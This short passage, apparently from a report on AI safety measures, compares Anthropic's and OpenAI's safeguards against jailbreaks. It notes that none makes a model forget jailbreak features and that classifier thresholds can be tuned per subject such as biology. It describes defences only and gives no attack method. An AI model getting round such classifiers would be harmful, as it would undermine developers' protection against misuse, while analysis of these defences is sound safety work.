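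None of the safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI list in these documents makes a model forget jailbreak features. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's improvement to new training techniques it does not describe, which could include a related method. Detection has a practical advantage over forgetting because a developer can adjust a classifier's threshold for one subject, such as biology, without changing how the model answers everything else.
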